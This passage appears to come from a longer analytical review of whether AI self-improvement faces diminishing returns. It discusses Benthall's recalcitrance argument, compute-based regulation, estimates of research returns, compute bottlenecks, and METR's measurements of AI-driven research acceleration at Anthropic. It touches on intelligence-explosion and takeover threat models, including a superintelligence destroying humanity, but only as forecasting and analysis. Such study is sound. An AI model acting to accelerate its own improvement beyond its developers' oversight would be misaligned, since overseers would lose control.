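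An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best chess move from the rules without playing a game, so these programs were not, strictly speaking, learning new facts about the world. In Benthall's table, self-play therefore improves the accuracy of a calculation that is too large to do exactly. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play through self-play, so at least in board games it started very far from a perfect update.

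The method depends on a quick and reliable check. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the weighted coin is fair and simulates a thousand flips. About half will come up heads, and if the agent treats them as evidence, it will become more confident in its mistake. Only real flips can correct it. Simulating an election or drug trial has the same problem if the simulation is wrong, and the real result may take years.

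Human experts face a similar difficulty. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's finding that weather forecasters and chess masters become skilled, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers often do not. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether it was right, whereas intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never find out. An AI doing the analyst's job would have the same trouble learning from experience, however fast it could think.

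### From prediction to policy

Benthall expects many competing systems instead of one dominant one. He also concludes that if data and hardware limit the growth of intelligence, the people who regulate computing equipment and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

Scarcity of data and hardware is not by itself a reason to expect many competitors. If these resources matter most, a company or government that bought most of the supply could get far ahead of everyone else, even with ordinary algorithms.

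A LessWrong commenter doubted that the regulation could work, arguing that rules strict enough to stop someone from building a powerful AI might also stop a company from running its own IT department or hosting an online game, and that no government could impose them on other countries. In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, Togelius (2023) objects on similar grounds to laws limiting which AI systems people may develop.

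Lawmakers have since worked around the first of these problems by counting the operations used to train a model. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

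A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach even the EU's threshold, so the rules would not cover an ordinary game server. They mostly require reports, tests and safety plans, and do not ration hardware as the commenter feared. They also leave the international problem unsolved. A fixed threshold becomes less effective whenever someone finds an algorithm that achieves the same ability with less computation, so algorithm designers still matter to regulators.

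Benthall's abstract is as confident as his subtitle. He writes there that the paper "considers and rejects" the possibility of a superintelligence destroying humanity. He admits that his case is "not a decisive argument" only in the body of the paper, once after the growth models and again after the analysis of prediction. In the body he supports a more modest proposal, to study recalcitrance one task at a time instead of guessing at it for intelligence as a whole.

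Benthall does not appear to have revised the argument since, though his later work is still concerned with data. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) considers AI operated by organizations with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care like the one a doctor owes a patient. It presents this duty as a remedy for the weakness of consumer consent, since most people agree to the use of their data without reading the contract. The article gives designers a procedure for building such systems and treats loyalty as a form of AI alignment, so designers have a larger role in it than in the earlier paper. It addresses whose interests an AI serves, not how quickly an AI could improve itself.

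## What AI research since 2017 shows about diminishing returns

Benthall proposed studying recalcitrance one task at a time. The most important task for self-improvement is AI research, and economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure how quickly it gets harder.

### Thorstad's case for rising recalcitrance

Thorstad (2022) gives the fullest later statement of the sceptical view in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer.

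Thorstad cites figures from several fields. In the United States, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. For computer chips, he relies on the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He doubts that AI systems doing research would escape the problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

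Thorstad adds that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of a program's work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the program runs only ten times faster. In AI development, the slow parts might be mining, power generation and building chip factories. Physics also limits how much chips can improve. By 2019 the smallest transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers could not push much more power through a chip without overheating it.

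Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the returns on thinking could stay high. His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence do not seem to have become drastically harder. Yudkowsky also thought the history of science was a poor guide, because scientists' brains stayed the same while their problems got harder, whereas a self-improving AI would get better at research.

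Unlike drug approvals and crop yields, evolution is at least evidence about general intelligence. But nobody knows how strongly selection favoured intelligence at each stage. If language and tools gave clever hominids a larger advantage, selection for intelligence would have strengthened, which could have hidden a rise in recalcitrance. Yudkowsky's point about scientists' brains is a good reason to expect effort to grow, but it leaves open whether effort would grow fast enough.

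### How much harder is too much

An AI that becomes twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same computers. If each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice the effort of the one before, the AI completes every doubling in the same time, and its efficiency grows exponentially. Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the last, and slower if it takes more.

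Thorstad's chip figures fall well on the fast side of this line. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If chip designers had been programs running on their own chips, and every doubling had doubled their output, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

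The recalcitrance of hardware fell in Bostrom's sense of the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, although Thorstad concludes that it rose. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more effort in 2014 than in 1971, but adding a thousand transistors took far less. Thorstad is right that Bostrom was too optimistic in supposing that recalcitrance fell in exact inverse proportion to capacity, but the error was small on this measure.

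The sceptical conclusion also assumes that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only steady gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The measures of those gains have the same ambiguity of scale as Elo ratings. More hardware can also run more copies of an AI, which adds to research effort even if no copy gets smarter.

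Researchers now summarize diminishing returns with one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. We can express r in Benthall's terms if research effort is proportional to the AI's ability. With constant recalcitrance, ability rises in proportion to cumulative effort, so r is 1. With Benthall's linearly rising recalcitrance, doubling ability takes four times the cumulative effort, so r is 1/2. If recalcitrance follows the power law I^p used earlier, r is 1/(1 + p).

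| r | p | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.4 times | faster than exponential |
| 1 | 0 (constant recalcitrance) | 2 times | exponential |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 2.8 times | quadratic |
| 0.5 | 1 (Benthall's straight line) | 4 times | linear |

### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to compare how often software efficiency doubles with how often research effort doubles. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If research effort doubled every year, r was 1.5, and if it doubled every six months, r was 0.75. Their estimate of the halving time is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, but research effort is even harder to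 measure. Researchers usually count authors, papers or staff, which leaves out how skilled people were and what computers they used.

Epoch AI's estimates of r for particular kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. The estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually complete records, and about 1.4 for computer vision. Neither field closely resembles the design of general-purpose AI.

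In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, chose a central value of 1.2 for r and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, recalcitrance would rise more steeply than Benthall's straight line, and at the high end it would fall quickly. They assumed that AI had taken over all the research and that r would decline as software approached its limits. Their model gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. These percentages depend heavily on the range for r, which they set by judgement.

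### Whether research would run short of computers

Most of the data behind these estimates come from years in which laboratories acquired more computers as well as more researchers. In a software-only explosion, AI labour would multiply while the stock of computers stayed fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

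(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If only labour grows, its returns are 0.55 times the returns to both inputs together. This reduces an r of 1.4 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden already allow roughly for this in their range.

Even this formula may overstate how much extra labour helps, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computers. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raises the same issue about code. AI can write far more code, but the value of the extra code depends on how well code can substitute for the thinking, experiments and communication that make up the rest of a researcher's work.

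How much extra labour speeds up research depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power. Suppose the two count equally. In a formula like Greenblatt's, ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast, and adding more labour can speed it up without limit. If labour is a poorer substitute for computing power (an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7), ten times the labour makes research about 2.5 times as fast, and even unlimited labour could make it only 5.7 times as fast. A laboratory whose research had sped up two- or threefold could not easily tell which formula applied.

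In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. In their basic model, labour substituted easily. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, neither input was of much use without the other. With only four companies and ten years of data, they could not say which model was right.

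Another 2025 study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives a reason to expect a shortage. It traced most of the efficiency gains since 2012 to changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI with a fixed stock of computers might never run the large experiments that reveal the next such change.

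Better choice of experiments could ease the shortage. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) measured this skill, which it calls taste, on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. A model scored 2 if it matched the best human expert's result with half the computing power. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the expert may be small.

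The best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing power saved, compared with every 14 months before, but it did not accelerate when measured by final score. Both results can be true if scores level off during a project, because a slightly better score then corresponds to a large saving in computing power. The saving is the relevant measure for the dispute about bottlenecks, though experiments of this size cannot show whether AI would find improvements that appear only at large scale.

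### Fast progress on tasks with checkable answers

Thorstad challenged believers in an explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so. METR has since supplied a candidate, a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's original plot, horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

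The new tests also included work that calls for judgement, where the models did worse. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated on three measures of capability, but these mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training works best. An AI that improves quickly at such tasks could still be slow to improve at choosing a research direction.

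Until recently, sceptics could point to direct evidence that AI contributed little to software or AI research. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. In 2026 METR tested AI agents on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that the agents' unaided work had added little to progress, and that people had put in effort worth an estimated $250,000.

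The broader claim that AI adds little to AI research is now out of date. The 2025 trial used tools from early that year, and the NanoGPT test left out the newest models, including Opus 5. In TasteVal, a later model chose experiments better than experts did, and METR itself now attributes a large speed-up at Anthropic mostly to AI. But the programmers in the 2025 trial wrongly believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is still a reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

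### From faster progress to recalcitrance

The most detailed measurement of AI's effect on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. On an index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times for Anthropic's models but only 1.4 times when METR included other developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

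None of this measures recalcitrance directly, because recalcitrance also depends on how much effort went in. If progress doubled because Anthropic put in twice the effort, research got no harder, but if it took ten times the effort, research got five times as hard.

The effort put into AI research certainly rose. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that, by Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work.

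Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in labour that would explain the doubled rate. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If software alone caused the doubling, it must have improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments did not speed up, labour must have risen by the square of that figure. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase. She raises this to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

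Whether research got much harder depends on how one counts research effort. If labour grew twelvefold, which is the staff's figure, and software progress became 2.5 to 3 times as fast, each doubling of efficiency now takes four to five times as much labour. If labour and computing power for experiments count equally, and that computing power stayed the same, total effort rose only about 3.5 times, and each doubling takes roughly 15% to 40% more effort.

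Tadepalli doubts that computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more computers. In Greenblatt's formula, labour has to rise 3.5 times to double progress by itself, but only twofold if computing power doubles too. Tadepalli calculates that if computing power did double, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. But Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that growth in computing power had not accelerated. You's figures cover all of Anthropic's computing, including what it uses to serve customers, so they don't show how much went to experiments.

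If Davidson is right about computing power, the doubling rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, which holds that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows with it. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, and that the evidence for an accelerating feedback loop "could go either way". Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding would require AI's contribution to grow faster than ideas get harder to find, and one year of faster progress is a short record to judge by.

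*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.
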